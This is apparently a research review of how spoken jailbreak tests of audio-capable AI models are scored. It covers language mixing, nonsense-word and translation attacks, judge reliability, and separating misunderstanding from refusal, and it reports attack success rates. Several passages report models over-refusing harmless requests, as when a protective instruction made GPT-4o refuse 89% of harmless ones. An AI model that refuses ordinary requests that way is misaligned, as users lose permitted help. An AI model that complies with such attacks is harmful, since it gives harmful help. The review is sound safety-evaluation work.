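GPT-realtime-2 gave the fewest unsafe answers of the eight models tested with RedVox, but 9.9% of its answers were safe by accident, without showing that it had understood the request. The figure was under 5% for each of the other models. If only safe answers that show understanding count, Qwen3-Omni leads with roughly 88%, against roughly 85% for GPT-realtime-2. Both figures are sums of published percentages, and the gap is small. Still, GPT-realtime-2 may owe part of its low rate of unsafe answers to not understanding what people said.

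The 9.9% probably understates how often the model misunderstands spoken requests, because only about a quarter of the RedVox entries are spoken. If all the misunderstandings came from that quarter, they would make up about 40% of the answers to spoken requests. The true share must be lower, but the model's large gap between native and non-native speakers of English suggests that speech caused many of the misunderstandings.

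Ceccatelli and colleagues studied speech made harder to follow by mixing languages. They translated the 100 harmful requests of JailbreakBench from English into German, Spanish, French and Italian, and had GPT-4o mix pairs of languages within a sentence, as many bilingual people do. One synthetic voice read everything, and a speaker of all five languages checked the texts and the recordings. The table gives the average over the nine models.

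| Spoken request | Refused | Deflected | Jailbroken |
|---|---|---|---|
| One language | 81.5% | 2.0% | 16.4% |
| English mixed with another language | 79.3% | 3.7% | 17.0% |
| Two languages other than English | 69.8% | 9.3% | 20.9% |

Between the first row and the last, refusals fell by almost 12 points. Deflections accounted for about 7 of those points and jailbreaks for about 4.5. The fall in refusals was more than twice as large as the rise in harmful answers, so counting only refusals would have overstated the loss of safety. Counting only harmful answers would have missed that the models misunderstood requests more than four times as often.

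The averages combine opposite patterns. Audio Flamingo 3 refused 66.4% of requests in one language and 44.7% in two languages other than English, but its jailbreak rate rose by only 4 points. Deflections rose from 9.6% to 27.3%, which accounts for most of the drop in refusals. Ceccatelli and colleagues had to run this model as a cascaded system because it otherwise described the recordings instead of answering them. Errors in its own transcripts may therefore explain many of the off-topic replies.

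When the languages were mixed, SALMONN's jailbreak rate fell from 24.8% to 10.7% and its refusal rate rose from 72.0% to 84.3%. But it also refused 69.2% of harmless requests in mixed speech and carried out only 12.7% of them. Because it carried out so few requests of any kind, the fall in jailbreaks is weak evidence that it became safer.

These results all come from one clear synthetic voice, so the deflection rates don't show how often these models would misunderstand real bilingual speakers. Ceccatelli and colleagues chose clean speech as a first controlled setting and left accents, hesitations and background noise, which would probably cause more misunderstandings, for later work.

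### How well the judges agree with people

Ceccatelli and colleagues had two people, both native speakers of English, German and Italian, label 180 answers, 60 from each of the judge's three categories. The judge's labels matched theirs in 85.0% of 360 comparisons, two per answer. The two people agreed with each other on 86.7% of the answers.

| The judge's label | People said refused | People said deflected | People said jailbroken |
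|---|---|---|---|
| Refused | 106 | 12 | 2 |
| Deflected | 1 | 103 | 16 |
| Jailbroken | 0 | 23 | 97 |

The judge almost never confused refusals with jailbreaks. Ceccatelli and colleagues take this as support for their main findings, and it is good evidence that the judge can tell a refusal from harmful help. The judge was less reliable on deflections, as people classed 19% of the answers it called jailbroken as deflections. The judge and the people agreed least on mixed speech without English, at 76.7%, which is also where the models seemed to misunderstand most.

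The 12 answers in the top row matter because people thought that 10% of the judge's refusals were really deflections. Models refused about 80% of single-language requests, so an error of that size would add about 8 percentage points to a reported deflection rate of only 2.0%. The real figure for those tests is probably lower, because the sample contains more mixed and altered speech than they did. But refusals are so much more common than deflections that even a small error in labelling them can outweigh all the reported deflections.

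Savoldi and colleagues drew 250 answers at random, spread evenly over languages, models and kinds of request, and two people labelled each one. The judge's macro F1 score was 0.94 for deciding whether an answer was related to the request, 0.89 for separating safe answers from the rest, and 0.79 for telling safe, controversial and unsafe answers apart. Macro F1 measures how well the judge finds each label and then averages over the labels, so 1 is perfect and a rare label counts as much as a common one.

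The figure relevant to misunderstandings, 0.94, depends on very few cases, because only 9 of the 250 answers were unrelated to the request. A judge that missed two of those nine and made no other mistake would also score 0.94. Finding seven out of nine is compatible with a true detection rate of about 45% to 94%, so the 9.9% for GPT-realtime-2 could be too low. A team could use a random sample to estimate how common misunderstandings are. Because such a sample contains few of them, the team could also check the judge on a sample like that of Ceccatelli and colleagues, which contains many but can't show how common they are in general.

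### Hard cases

The simplest hard case is a model that mishears a harmful request and gives harmless advice, as in the farm example. Scoring responses only as safe or unsafe counts this one as safe, while searching for refusal phrases counts it as a failure to refuse. Neither label describes it well, because the model did not recognise the danger or help with the harmful request.

RedVox includes requests about self-harm, and the list those requests came from puts any answer that fails to direct a person to appropriate health resources under that heading. If someone tells a voice assistant that they want to hurt themselves, and it misunderstands and cheerfully talks about something else, the reply is not safe and should probably count as a failure, even though its content is harmless.

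A model can also mishear a harmless request as a harmful one. If a person asks how to make a bath bomb and the model misses "bath", a refusal is a sensible response to what it heard. Testers can see this mistake only if they include harmless requests, and even then it looks the same as excessive caution. The nine models that Ceccatelli and colleagues tested refused 24.6% of harmless requests in one language and 27.3% in two languages other than English. JailbreakBench's harmless requests are designed to resemble its harmful ones, so a model might refuse one even if it heard every word. For example, one asks for a program that encrypts a user's files.

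Ceccatelli and colleagues tested a protective instruction that told models to work out what an unclear request meant, in English, before answering. With it, GPT-4o refused 88.2% of the harmful requests and 89.3% of the harmless ones, compared with 86.6% and 10.8% without it. With the instruction, the high refusal rate for harmful requests was therefore no longer evidence that the model could tell them from harmless ones.

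The same confusion can occur in reverse, when a tester measures understanding and the model refuses. Speech recognition tests have no label for a refusal, so any reply other than a transcript counts as wrong words. In *When Audio-Language Models Fail to Leverage Multimodal Context for Dysarthric Speech Recognition*, Moure, Pokel and colleagues (2026) tested models on recordings of people with dysarthria, a disorder that makes speech hard to articulate. Audio Flamingo 3 had a word error rate of 49.5% when it received the audio without a task instruction, because it often described or commented on the recording instead of transcribing it. With a structured instruction, the rate fell to about 16%, which suggests the model had understood much more than its first score indicated.

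A model that refused to transcribe someone would be scored the same way. Moure and colleagues cap the error for a single recording at 100%, so a refusal would normally count as if the model had misheard every word. If a model with an average error of 14% refused one recording in ten, its average would rise to about 23%. A reader would conclude that the model struggles with disordered speech, when the problem was refusals. Better training recordings would not help with unnecessary refusals.

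Speaker recognition has the same problem, and here a refusal may be deliberate, since a company might reasonably train its model not to compare people's voices, to protect their privacy. *SEA-SPEECHBENCH* (Liao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests models on speech from Southeast Asia, and in one task a model hears two clips and says whether the same person is speaking. The team labels each answer by checking its words against a fixed list, which covers only a match or a mismatch, so a refusal fits neither label.

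Suppose that half of the pairs match and half do not, and that a refusal counts as a wrong answer. One model declines 40% of the pairs and gets all the others right. Another answers every pair and gets 75% right. Liao and colleagues use macro F1 for this task, and both models would score 0.75. The score therefore does not distinguish a model that often refuses but hears accurately from one that always answers but makes more mistakes.

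### Models mishear some topics and speakers more than others

Recognition errors vary by topic as well as by speaker, so comparisons between topics can also be misleading. Ivry and Watanabe used two versions of Whisper to transcribe the harmful lines in their synthetic dialogues and compared the word error rates by topic.

| Topic | Large Whisper model | Small Whisper model |
|---|---|---|
| General or mixed harm | 3.05% | 7.58% |
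| Self-harm | 2.83% | 7.25% |
| Dangerous activities | 1.80% | 4.82% |
| Deception | 1.80% | 5.13% |
| Violence | 1.55% | 4.13% |
| Hate | 1.53% | 4.06% |
| Sexual content | 1.53% | 4.81% |
| Harassment | 1.51% | 4.42% |

The error rate for self-harm is almost twice that for hate. If errors were independent across words, the large model would get at least one word wrong in about 29% of 12-word requests about self-harm and 17% of those about hate. Real errors tend to cluster, so the true shares are probably lower, but the gap would remain. A cascaded assistant could therefore seem safer on self-harm than on hate only because its transcripts of self-harm requests contain errors more often.

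Ivry and Watanabe expect the pattern to persist with real speech, since re-voicing harmless lines with TTS added almost no errors. That check doesn't settle the question, because TTS also voiced the self-harm lines and might have read them less clearly than the harmless ones. A line's severity had no consistent effect on the error rate, so the topic seems to matter more than how extreme the words are. Nobody has repeated the comparison with human speakers, and doing so for self-harm lines would need a lot of care.

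Chen and colleagues found that assistants also answered ordinary questions worse for people with Indian or Philippine accents than for Australian, British or American speakers. Answer quality dropped more with real recordings than with synthetic accents, so a tester who relies on accent settings would underestimate these misunderstandings.

In RedVox, GPT-realtime-2 scored about 15 points worse for men than for women on the scale that Savoldi and colleagues used for native and non-native speakers. As with the non-native speakers, misunderstanding probably explains most of the gap. The gap may have little to do with gender, because nine of the ten German speakers were men, and the model gave answers that were safe by accident most often in German, at about 16%, compared with 8% or 9% in the other languages.

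### Models that understand and still comply

Misunderstanding explains some apparent refusals, but not all failures. Ceccatelli and colleagues argue that a model goes off-topic when it fails to understand a request, so a loss of understanding alone should produce fewer jailbreaks. The models carried out 70.9% of harmless requests spoken in one language, but 55.7% when the speech mixed two languages other than English, and deflections rose from 4.6% to 16.7%. Jailbreaks still rose in eight of the nine models.

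To compare safety with understanding, the team also tested each model on solving spoken maths problems, transcribing speech, and sorting recordings into seven topics. The table shows five of the nine models. The transcription score measures how many words the transcript shares with the original, where 100 is a perfect match.

| Model | Maths problems solved | Transcription score | Topics identified | Jailbroken, all languages |
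|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97.9% | 97.8 | 76.6% | 4.8% |
| GPT-4o | 91.8% | 87.3 | 66.3% | 11.1% |
| Voxtral | 72.9% | 63.2 | 73.0% | 48.3% |
| Gemma 4 | 14.8% | 95.3 | 68.3% | 29.2% |
| Gemma 3n | 2.1% | 94.0 | 66.5% | 8.2% |

Voxtral understood speech well enough to solve almost three quarters of the maths problems, and gave harmful answers to nearly half of the harmful requests. In mixed speech without English, it still carried out 68.5% of the harmless requests and 49.8% of the harmful ones. Misunderstanding therefore can't be the main cause of its safety problem.

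The tests of understanding give conflicting results. Voxtral's transcription score was 94.6 in English but between 49 and 60 in the other four languages. It probably could not have solved so many maths problems if it had heard only half of the words, so it may have been writing something other than a plain transcript, such as a translation. Gemma 3n transcribed speech almost perfectly but solved almost no maths problems, which could reflect poor arithmetic or the way it formats answers. The harmless requests are the most useful check because they have the same length, style and voice as the harmful ones.

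Ceccatelli and colleagues also assume that a model either understands a request or does not, but a model can understand the subject and miss the one word that makes the request harmful. One JailbreakBench request is for a business model for a fake charity that uses donations for personal gain. A model that missed "fake" and part of the ending might describe how to run a charity, and the judge would have to decide whether that answer is off-topic or partial help. The judge and the people who checked it disagreed most often over this distinction.

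A second experiment supports the same conclusion. Ceccatelli and colleagues added invented, meaningless words to the requests. At the highest density of these words, average refusals fell from 76.2% to 63.4% and jailbreaks rose from 18.4% to 24.6%. The researchers suggest that the models stopped recognising the dangerous terms but understood enough of the rest to comply. That would be a kind of misunderstanding, so the results are much stronger evidence against complete incomprehension as the cause than against partial mishearing.

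Gemini 2.5 Pro provides the strongest counter-evidence. It carried out 76.6% of harmless requests in one language and 74.4% of those that mixed two languages other than English, so mixing languages barely affected its understanding. Its jailbreak rate still rose from 2.7% to 7.9%, and the 95% intervals don't overlap. GPT-4o's rate rose from 6.8% to 16.8%, though its compliance with harmless requests also fell by about 8 percentage points. Some of the increase may come from leaving out English, because the single-language average includes it and models usually refuse most reliably in English. Even so, weaker safety training in other languages is a more likely cause for Gemini than misunderstanding.

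## Separating misunderstanding from safety in the numbers

An attack success rate can fall because a model refuses more often or because it understands less of what people say to it. A short formula separates the two:

$$h = u\,c + (1-u)\,m$$

Here *h* is the measured harm (the attack success rate), *u* is the share of requests the model understood, *c* is the rate of harmful compliance among those, and *m* is the rate of harmful answers among the requests it misunderstood. Few misunderstandings end in harm, so (1 − *u*)*m* is usually small and *h* is close to *uc*. Halving either *u* or *c* therefore roughly halves *h*, but only the drop in *c* makes the model safer.

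### An invented example

Suppose a tester plays 100 harmful requests to a model in a synthetic voice, then the same 100 in a human voice. The numbers in this example are invented.

| | Synthetic voice | Human voice |
|---|---|---|
| Requests understood | 98 | 75 |
| Harmful answers | 10 | 9 |
| Harmful answers, share of all requests | 10.0% | 9.0% |
| Harmful answers, share of understood requests | 10.2% | 12.0% |
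| Harmful answers on the 75 requests understood in both voices | 9 | 9 |

The 75 requests that the model understood in the human voice are all among the 98 that it understood in the synthetic one, and every harmful answer followed an understood request, so *m* is zero. The human voice looks slightly safer in the raw rates but riskier when harmful answers are divided by understood requests. On the 75 requests understood in both voices, the model gave 9 harmful answers to each voice, so there is no difference.

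The human rate (12.0%) and the synthetic rate (10.2%) differ because they cover different requests. The model understood 23 requests only in the synthetic voice, and it gave a harmful answer to just one of them (4%). These requests lower the synthetic rate but are not counted in the human rate. This could easily happen in practice. The name of an unusual chemical, for instance, is hard to make out in a human recording and tends to trigger a refusal when the model does understand it.

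The tester does not know how the model would have answered the 25 requests that it misunderstood in the human voice. The human rate stays at 9% if it would have refused them all, and rises to (9 + 25)/100, or 34%, if it would have helped with them all. For the synthetic voice, with only 2 misunderstood requests, the range is 10% to 12%. The upper limit for the human voice is pessimistic, since a model that helps with about one understood request in eight is unlikely to help with all 25. The synthetic recordings offer a better guess for 23 of the 25, because the model understood those requests in that voice and helped with one. If it would have answered the human speaker the same way, the human rate would be about 10%. But that guess assumes that the voice does not affect whether the model helps once it has understood the words, which is what the tester set out to check.

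The same limits can be calculated for published results. In the tests by Savoldi and colleagues, GPT-realtime-2 gave unsafe answers to about 1% of requests, and another 9.9% of its answers were safe by accident, so its unsafe rate with perfect understanding would be between about 1% and 11%. Qwen3-Omni gave unsafe answers to about 3% of requests, and fewer than 5% of its answers were safe by accident, so its range is about 3% to 8%. Because the ranges overlap, we can't tell from these data which model would be safer if both understood everything.

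### Harm after a misunderstanding

For the RedVox tests, *m* is roughly 9%. This is the share of answers that were unrelated to the request but still at least controversial (0.34%), divided by the share that were unrelated in the hand-checked sample (3.6%). The second share is only nine answers, so the estimate is uncertain. If a model misunderstood half of the spoken requests, the same *m* would add almost 5 percentage points to the measured harm.

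Models can also often give harmful answers to requests they have misunderstood. Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy (2026), in *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety*, tested chat models that can fetch web pages. They typed harmful requests in seven languages, each with the address of an English page that helped with the harmful goal. In a separate test, they asked each model to summarise the goal of each request. For the four smallest models, in Igbo, Swahili, Lao and Haitian Creole, 71.0% of answers were harmful when the model had understood the request and 53.7% when it had not, excluding requests to reproduce copyrighted text. The models could probably repeat the harmful page's contents without knowing what the user wanted. A voice assistant that searches the web could do the same after mishearing its user.

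Some scoring methods count misunderstandings as successful jailbreaks. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) compares three ways of scoring the same answers to typed jailbreaks. One attack, which translates a harmful request into a language with little text online, counted as successful in 144 of 150 cases (96.0%) when the scorer looked for refusal phrases, in 94 (62.7%) according to a model trained to score jailbreaks, and in only 4 (2.7%) according to a third scorer. It ranked first among eight attacks under two of the scorers and last under the third. Of 50 answers examined from one model, Vicuna, 31 merely translated the request back into English, which explains much of the gap. Vicuna had apparently mistaken the request for a translation exercise. An audio model that transcribes a request instead of answering it would cause the same scoring error, so its misunderstandings would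 raise the attack success rate instead of lowering it.

### How often a harmless answer is a refusal

Nobody seems to have counted this for a wide range of human voices, but two studies of typed requests show how large the problem can get when a model processes its input poorly.

Nawal and colleagues ran a second experiment in which the request was in English, but the web page was in another language and the model had to answer in that language. A language model then sorted the harmless answers into genuine refusals, answers that declined because of language difficulty, and answers that failed to do the task, such as incoherent ones. Of 200 harmless answers in Chinese or Hindi from the four smallest models, 40.0% were refusals and 51.5% were language difficulties or failures. In Igbo and Swahili, 17.9% were refusals and 79.2% were language difficulties or failures. For the six larger models,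 refusals made up 70% to 91% of harmless answers in every language.

Some of the answers counted as failures were generic and gave no usable help, which may reflect safety behavior rather than misunderstanding. Without them, the share of difficulties and failures in Chinese and Hindi falls from 51.5% to 34.5%, which is still high. No human checked how the answers were sorted, so the exact shares are uncertain.

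In *Red-Teaming Large Language Models in Low-Resource African Languages*, Anyanwu, Lemofouet and colleagues (2026) relied on human labellers instead. They gave six models 400 harmful requests in English, Nigerian Pidgin and Yoruba, which about 42 million people speak in West Africa. Two native speakers of each language labelled a sample of about 120 answers per model in that language, marking separately whether each answer was harmful and whether it showed understanding. The table covers four of the models.

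| Model | English: refused | English: harmful | English: understood | Yoruba: refused | Yoruba: harmful | Yoruba: understood |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 32B | 34% | 13% | 99% | 1% | 1% | 8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 21% | 34% | 82% | 0% | 11% | 8% |
| GPT-4o mini | 47% | 18% | 50% | 1% | 41% | 72% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 69% | 13% | 98% | 55% | 6% | 92% |

Qwen3 has the lowest attack success rate of any model in Yoruba, but the drop from 13% in English to 1% in Yoruba is not evidence that it is safer in Yoruba. It understood only 8% of the Yoruba requests and hardly ever refused. Among the requests it understood, harmful compliance was about 13% in English and 12% in Yoruba, assuming its harmful answers all followed understood requests. The Yoruba figure is almost worthless as an estimate because it comes from a single harmful answer among about ten understood requests. Gemini's low rate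 in Yoruba is much better evidence of safety, because Gemini understood 92% of the requests and refused more than half of them.

Llama 3.1 gave harmful answers to 11% of the Yoruba requests but understood 8%, so at least 3% of the requests were ones that the model answered harmfully and did not understand.

### Whether to drop the misunderstood requests

One remedy is to discard the misunderstood requests and score the rest, as *Evaluation of Audio Language Models for Fairness, Safety, and Security* does. In its tests, a synthetic female voice with an American accent read 1,400 harmful requests on 14 topics to Qwen2-Audio and Phi-4-Multimodal. A judge model first decided whether each answer showed that the model had understood the request. Only the answers that passed received one of four safety labels, ranging from refusal to direct harmful help.

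Phi-4-Multimodal refused 50.0% of the requests it understood, answered 39.6% harmlessly without refusing, and gave risky or harmful answers to 9.9%. Qwen2-Audio's figures were 46.2%, 41.9% and 11.4%. Even among understood requests, more than 40% of each model's harmless responses were not refusals.

The filter is used because a model should get no credit for safety on a request it did not understand. Qwen3's results in Yoruba show how large that undeserved credit can be. The rate among understood requests also better predicts what happens when a user repeats a request.

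The filter's effect on the harm rates depends on how many requests it removed. The paper does not report that number, but the published percentages allow an estimate. Each topic had 100 requests, and Phi-4-Multimodal's refusal rate of 30.93% on animal abuse fits 30 out of 97, which would mean the filter removed three. The same calculation for the other topics suggests that about 96% of Phi-4-Multimodal's answers and 91% of Qwen2-Audio's passed the check. Multiplying the harm rates by those shares gives about 9.6% and 10.4% of all requests, so the filter changed the rates by about one percentage point at most. This is reassuring for these two results, but the test used one clear voice, the easiest condition for filtering. With an accented speaker in a noisy kitchen, the filter might remove a quarter of the requests.

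Zhou, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Component Translation and Judge-Labelled Refusal*, argue against filtering. They took typed harmful requests in English and translated either the instruction ("write a script") or the harmful content ("exploit vulnerabilities") into Spanish or Chinese. In both languages, Gemini 2.5 Flash refused about 5.3 percentage points more often when the instruction was translated.

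The gap might come from misunderstanding, so the team asked Gemini in a separate query to recover both parts of each request. It recovered both for 70.4% of the 2,693 prompts. Among requests that Gemini recovered in both versions, the gap shrank to 4.6 points in Spanish and grew to 6.0 in Chinese. In an earlier pilot, the same restriction roughly halved a gap in harmful answers, from 7.2 to 3.8 points.

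Zhou and colleagues call this restriction "a sensitivity analysis and never the primary", because translating part of a request also affects whether a model understands it. Selecting on understanding therefore selects on an effect of the translation they were studying, and the remaining requests are a different population from the original set. Their results show that the direction of the change is hard to predict.

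Their objection applies fully to a comparison between a human and a synthetic voice, since the voice affects understanding. In the invented example, filtering each voice separately produced a false difference. Keeping only the 75 requests that the model understood in both voices removed that error, but the result covers only requests that the model understands in a human voice. The 25 excluded requests may be the ones with the most dangerous vocabulary.

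Filtering seems reasonable for describing one model in one voice, provided that the tester publishes the share understood. Zhou and colleagues have the better argument on comparing voices. A tester who wants to know how much harm people get when they ask once should look at the rate over all requests. The rate on requests understood in both voices helps explain that overall rate, and the limits for the misunderstood requests show how much remains unknown. When a model understands 96% of the requests, these numbers are nearly the same, so it hardly matters whether the tester filters.

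### How to check comprehension

All of these calculations need a comprehension check, and every available check misses something.

The easiest method is to run the recordings through a separate speech recogniser and compute the word error rate. A recogniser does not refuse requests, so safety training cannot distort the result. But in a 12-word request such as "write a letter asking pensioners to send money to a fake charity", a single error gives a word error rate of 8.3%, whether the recogniser transcribes "fake" as "safe" or drops the first "a". A 5% cut-off, like the one Qian and Li used, would remove both recordings. The recogniser's errors also show only how clear the recording is, not how the model under test interpreted it.

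Asking the model itself to repeat the request solves that problem and creates others. A model may decline to repeat harmful words, and a tester could mistake the refusal for a failure to hear them. It may also repeat words it does not understand, as Anyanwu and colleagues saw when Llama 3.1 8B returned Yoruba requests word for word. Asking the model to state the goal in its own words is a stricter test. In the probe by Nawal and colleagues, the four smallest models could summarise 99.2% of the English requests but only 10.0% to 48.4% of those in each of the four languages with the least text online. The model still answers in a separate run, though, and might catch a word in one run and miss it in the next. Asking about a recording's goal also tells the model that the recording has one. Nawal and colleagues therefore treat the link between understanding and harm as an association only.

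Testers can measure misunderstanding with harmless requests, which avoids the problem of models refusing to repeat harmful ones. The harmless requests have to be as hard to hear as the harmful ones, with the same voice and noise and equally rare words. If a model carries out 95% of them in a synthetic voice and 70% in a human one, it is misunderstanding much of the human speech. This check applies to a whole set of requests and cannot show which harmful ones the model misunderstood.

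When scoring harmless requests, Feng and colleagues told their judge to count an answer as a refusal if the model declined by citing limits on its capabilities or steered away without giving useful help. A model that said it could not make out the audio would count as refusing, so the 17.1% of harmless requests they reported as refused may include some misunderstandings.

The choice of check can change the result considerably. In the data of Ceccatelli and colleagues, if *u* is the share of harmless requests carried out, harmful compliance rises from 23% for speech in one language to 38% for speech that mixes two languages other than English. If *u* is instead the share of harmful requests that drew no off-topic answer, harmful compliance rises from 17% to 23%.

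A typed version of each request shows how the model responds when it receives every word correctly. If it refuses the typed request but talks about something else when it hears the spoken one, it almost certainly misheard. If the typed request also gets a muddled answer, mishearing is not the cause. The comparison is less useful when both versions get sensible but different kinds of answers, because models often have weaker safety training for speech and can be less safe with it even when they hear every word. In *Evaluation of Audio Language Models for Fairness, Safety, and Security*, safety was about 31% worse for speech than for text with Qwen2-Audio and 22% worse with Phi-4-Multimodal.

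The written follow-up in RedVox prevents some misunderstandings. In some entries the typed text shows only that someone wants advice, so the model still has to hear the subject in the recording. In others the text reveals the subject, and one question about self-harm would be enough for a refusal even if the recording were silent. To measure how often models mishear people, a tester would have to drop the follow-up.

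Finally, a judge can read the answer and decide whether the model understood. This needs no extra recordings, and in *Evaluation of Audio Language Models for Fairness, Safety, and Security* a team member agreed with the judge on 96% of these decisions. On the safety labels they agreed on only 68%, in a sample of 50. The method is weakest on bare refusals, because "Sorry, I can't help with that" doesn't show what the model heard. That judge's instructions allow a refusal to count as understanding, so a model that declined whenever the audio was unclear could still get a high score.

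Annotators can make the opposite mistake. In the study by Anyanwu and colleagues, GPT-4o mini refused 47% of the English requests and gave harmful answers to 18%, a total of 65%, but the annotators labeled only 50% as understood. Unless some answers were labeled both refused and harmful, at least 15% were labeled one or the other but not understood. The annotators also rated GPT-4o mini as understanding Yoruba better than English, which is hard to believe. They probably marked many short English refusals as not understood. Keeping only the responses labeled as understood would discard genuine refusals and raise GPT-4o mini's harm rate in English from 18% to 36%.

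### Paired tests on matched recordings

Matched recordings allow a more sensitive comparison than two overall rates, because each request serves as its own control. Requests that get the same kind of answer in both voices carry no information about a difference between the voices. Only the requests whose outcome changes do, and if the voice has no effect, each change is as likely to go one way as the other. With *n* changed requests, of which *k* went in the rarer direction, the probability of a split at least this uneven is

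$$p = 2\sum_{i=0}^{k}\binom{n}{i}\left(\frac{1}{2}\right)^{n}$$

This is the exact McNemar test, which Zhou and colleagues used for their comparison. (When the split is even, *p* is 1.) In Spanish, 14 requests were refused in only one version, 12 in one and 2 in the other. The sum is (1 + 14 + 91)/16,384, and doubling it gives a *p* of 0.013. The calculation excludes the other 174 requests, which had the same outcome in both versions.

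The team had planned six such tests and corrected for that number, since one of several tests can easily reach significance by chance. The correction raised the p-value from 0.013 to 0.065, above the usual limit of 0.05. A tester who compares ten models in five voices has to make a much larger correction.

A small test may be unable to show a statistically significant difference between voices. If a different voice changes the outcome of five requests, all in the same direction, *p* is 0.063, so a result below 0.05 needs at least six. In the two tests of spoken jailbreaks with human voices, which used 20 requests each, six is 30% of the requests.

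In the tests by Peng and colleagues, SALMONN's rates were 38.6% for the neutral synthetic voice and 33.5% for the human voices, a gap of about 13 of the 246 requests. These rates do not show how many requests had a different outcome when the voice changed. If the human figure came from a single speaker and exactly 13 outcomes changed, all in the same direction, *p* would be about 0.0002. If instead 67 changed, 40 one way and 27 the other, the gap would still be 13 requests, but *p* would be about 0.14.

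A paired table with three outcomes per request instead of two also shows whether the voices differ in safety or in understanding. The next table continues the invented example, with the added assumption that 8 of the 9 harmful answers on the shared 75 requests were to the same requests.

| | Human: refused | Human: harmful | Human: misunderstood | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Synthetic: refused** | 65 | 1 | 22 | 88 |
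| **Synthetic: harmful** | 1 | 8 | 1 | 10 |
| **Synthetic: misunderstood** | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| **Total** | 66 | 9 | 25 | 100 |

Three requests got a harmful answer in only one voice, two in the synthetic voice and one in the human voice (*p* = 1). Among the requests the model understood in both voices, one got a harmful answer only in the synthetic voice and one only in the human voice. The model understood 23 requests only in the synthetic voice and none only in the human voice, a split that would occur by chance about twice in ten million tries. The human voice made the model worse at understanding requests, but there is no sign that it changed how the model responded to the requests it understood.

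The test treats the pairs as independent, so repeated speakers or requests, as in the recordings of Qian and Li, can make *p* too small.

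## What a claim of voice robustness should report

Few of the groups that release speech-capable models publish data that would allow such a test. Savoldi and colleagues read the model cards, technical reports and papers for 38 models that accept speech and follow open-ended instructions, four of them commercial. They searched them for terms such as "jailbreak", "toxicity" and "red teaming" (having people try to make a model misbehave before release). For 11 models, the developers document a safety evaluation and name the languages it covered. Eight of those evaluations used only English, and the other three, which cover 8% of the 38 models, went beyond it. SeaLLMs-Audio's developers also tested Indonesian, Thai and Vietnamese, and Raon Speech's tested Korean. Microsoft tested Phi-4-Multimodal in eight languages, with data it has not released. The documents for three more models describe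 safety tests without naming any language.

A keyword search can miss tests described in other words, and developers may run tests without publishing them. The survey covers languages, kinds of input and evaluation methods, but not whether the test voices were human or synthetic.

### What developers publish about their own tests

OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) is an early example of a developer openly discussing the limits of testing with synthetic speech. OpenAI converted its written safety tests to speech with Voice Engine, its own TTS system, and scored the text of the model's spoken answers. The share of answers that were not unsafe was 0.95 for typed requests and 0.93 for spoken ones. OpenAI warned that errors in such a test could come from the TTS system instead of the model, and that synthetic requests might not represent how users speak because they leave out varied intonation,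 background noise and people talking over each other.

OpenAI then tested whether the voice affected how the model refused, using three of its standard voices and 27 English voice samples from speakers in many countries, and found no variation. OpenAI calls the 27 "human voices" in the card, but Voice Engine generated the recordings, so this was a test of 30 synthetic voices. OpenAI also reports anecdotal evidence that poor audio, background noise, echoes and interruptions made the model less safe. It had said that a synthetic test might miss the effects of some conditions, including noise.

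The card for GPT-Live, which OpenAI published in July 2026, goes further and gives separate results for real users and synthetic speech. The real recordings came from users who had agreed to share them. For the synthetic set, OpenAI generated difficult requests from its safety policies and converted them to speech. The table shows the scores for the six categories in both sets. A higher score is safer. The older model in the table is the one used in ChatGPT's Advanced Voice Mode.

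| Category | Real users, older model | Real users, GPT-Live-1 | Synthetic, older model | Synthetic, GPT-Live-1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual content | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.76 | 0.97 |
| Illicit behaviour | 0.74 | 0.97 | 0.63 | 0.97 |
| Mental health | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.57 | 0.84 |
| Personal data | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.90 | 0.97 |
| Emotional reliance | 0.88 | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.91 |
| Self-harm | 0.89 | 0.96 | 0.72 | 0.98 |

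The new model improved in every category with synthetic speech, but with real users it improved clearly in two, stayed about the same in three and got slightly worse on emotional reliance. The two sets contain different requests, so this difference may have nothing to do with the voice. OpenAI says that the real conversations are more ambiguous, have longer histories and include persistent users. It warns, much more clearly than most academic papers do, that good results on the synthetic set "may not translate to production behavior".

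The card does not name the TTS system, the voices or the accents, and it gives no sample sizes or confidence intervals. OpenAI calls the drop from 0.88 to 0.82 statistically insignificant. If each answer were scored as safe or unsafe, a drop that size would be significant at the usual 5% level with about 270 recordings per model, so the category probably has fewer than that.

OpenAI also built the real-user set around cases that the older models had handled badly, which puts them at a disadvantage in the comparison. It describes the procedure as transcribing the audio, generating the model's response and evaluating it, so it is unclear whether the model received the recording or, as in a cascaded system, only the transcript.

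The public record seems thinner for Google. According to the survey by Savoldi and colleagues, the documented safety tests for Gemini 3 cover only text and image input, although the model accepts speech. The same is true of Gemma 4, which anyone can download. Outside tests such as RedVox therefore provide much of the public evidence about how Google's models respond to harmful speech.

### What each claim needs

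The easiest claim to support is that a voice can jailbreak a model, since one harmful answer to a synthetic voice is enough if a person has checked it. The tester should still report how the audio reached the model and how many attempts failed first. An attack that works once in 600 tries matters less to most users than one that works every time.

A claim that a model refuses certain requests in certain synthetic voices needs more. The tester has to show that the model understood the requests and that it doesn't refuse harmless ones as well. A perfect score also needs an interval. If *n* independent requests produce no harmful answers, the highest true rate that is still reasonably compatible with the result is

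$$1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

at 95% confidence. A model that refuses all 100 harmful requests in JailbreakBench could still have a true rate of about 3% on requests of that kind. OpenAI's comparison of typed and spoken requests for GPT-4o supports a claim at this level.

To claim that refusals carry over to human speakers, a team needs matched recordings from a range of people and a limit, set beforehand, on how large a gap it would tolerate. Finding no significant difference between the voices is not enough, because a small test can easily miss one. If the team would accept a jailbreak success rate up to 5 percentage points higher with human recordings than with synthetic speech, it should show that the whole confidence interval for the difference lies below 5 points.

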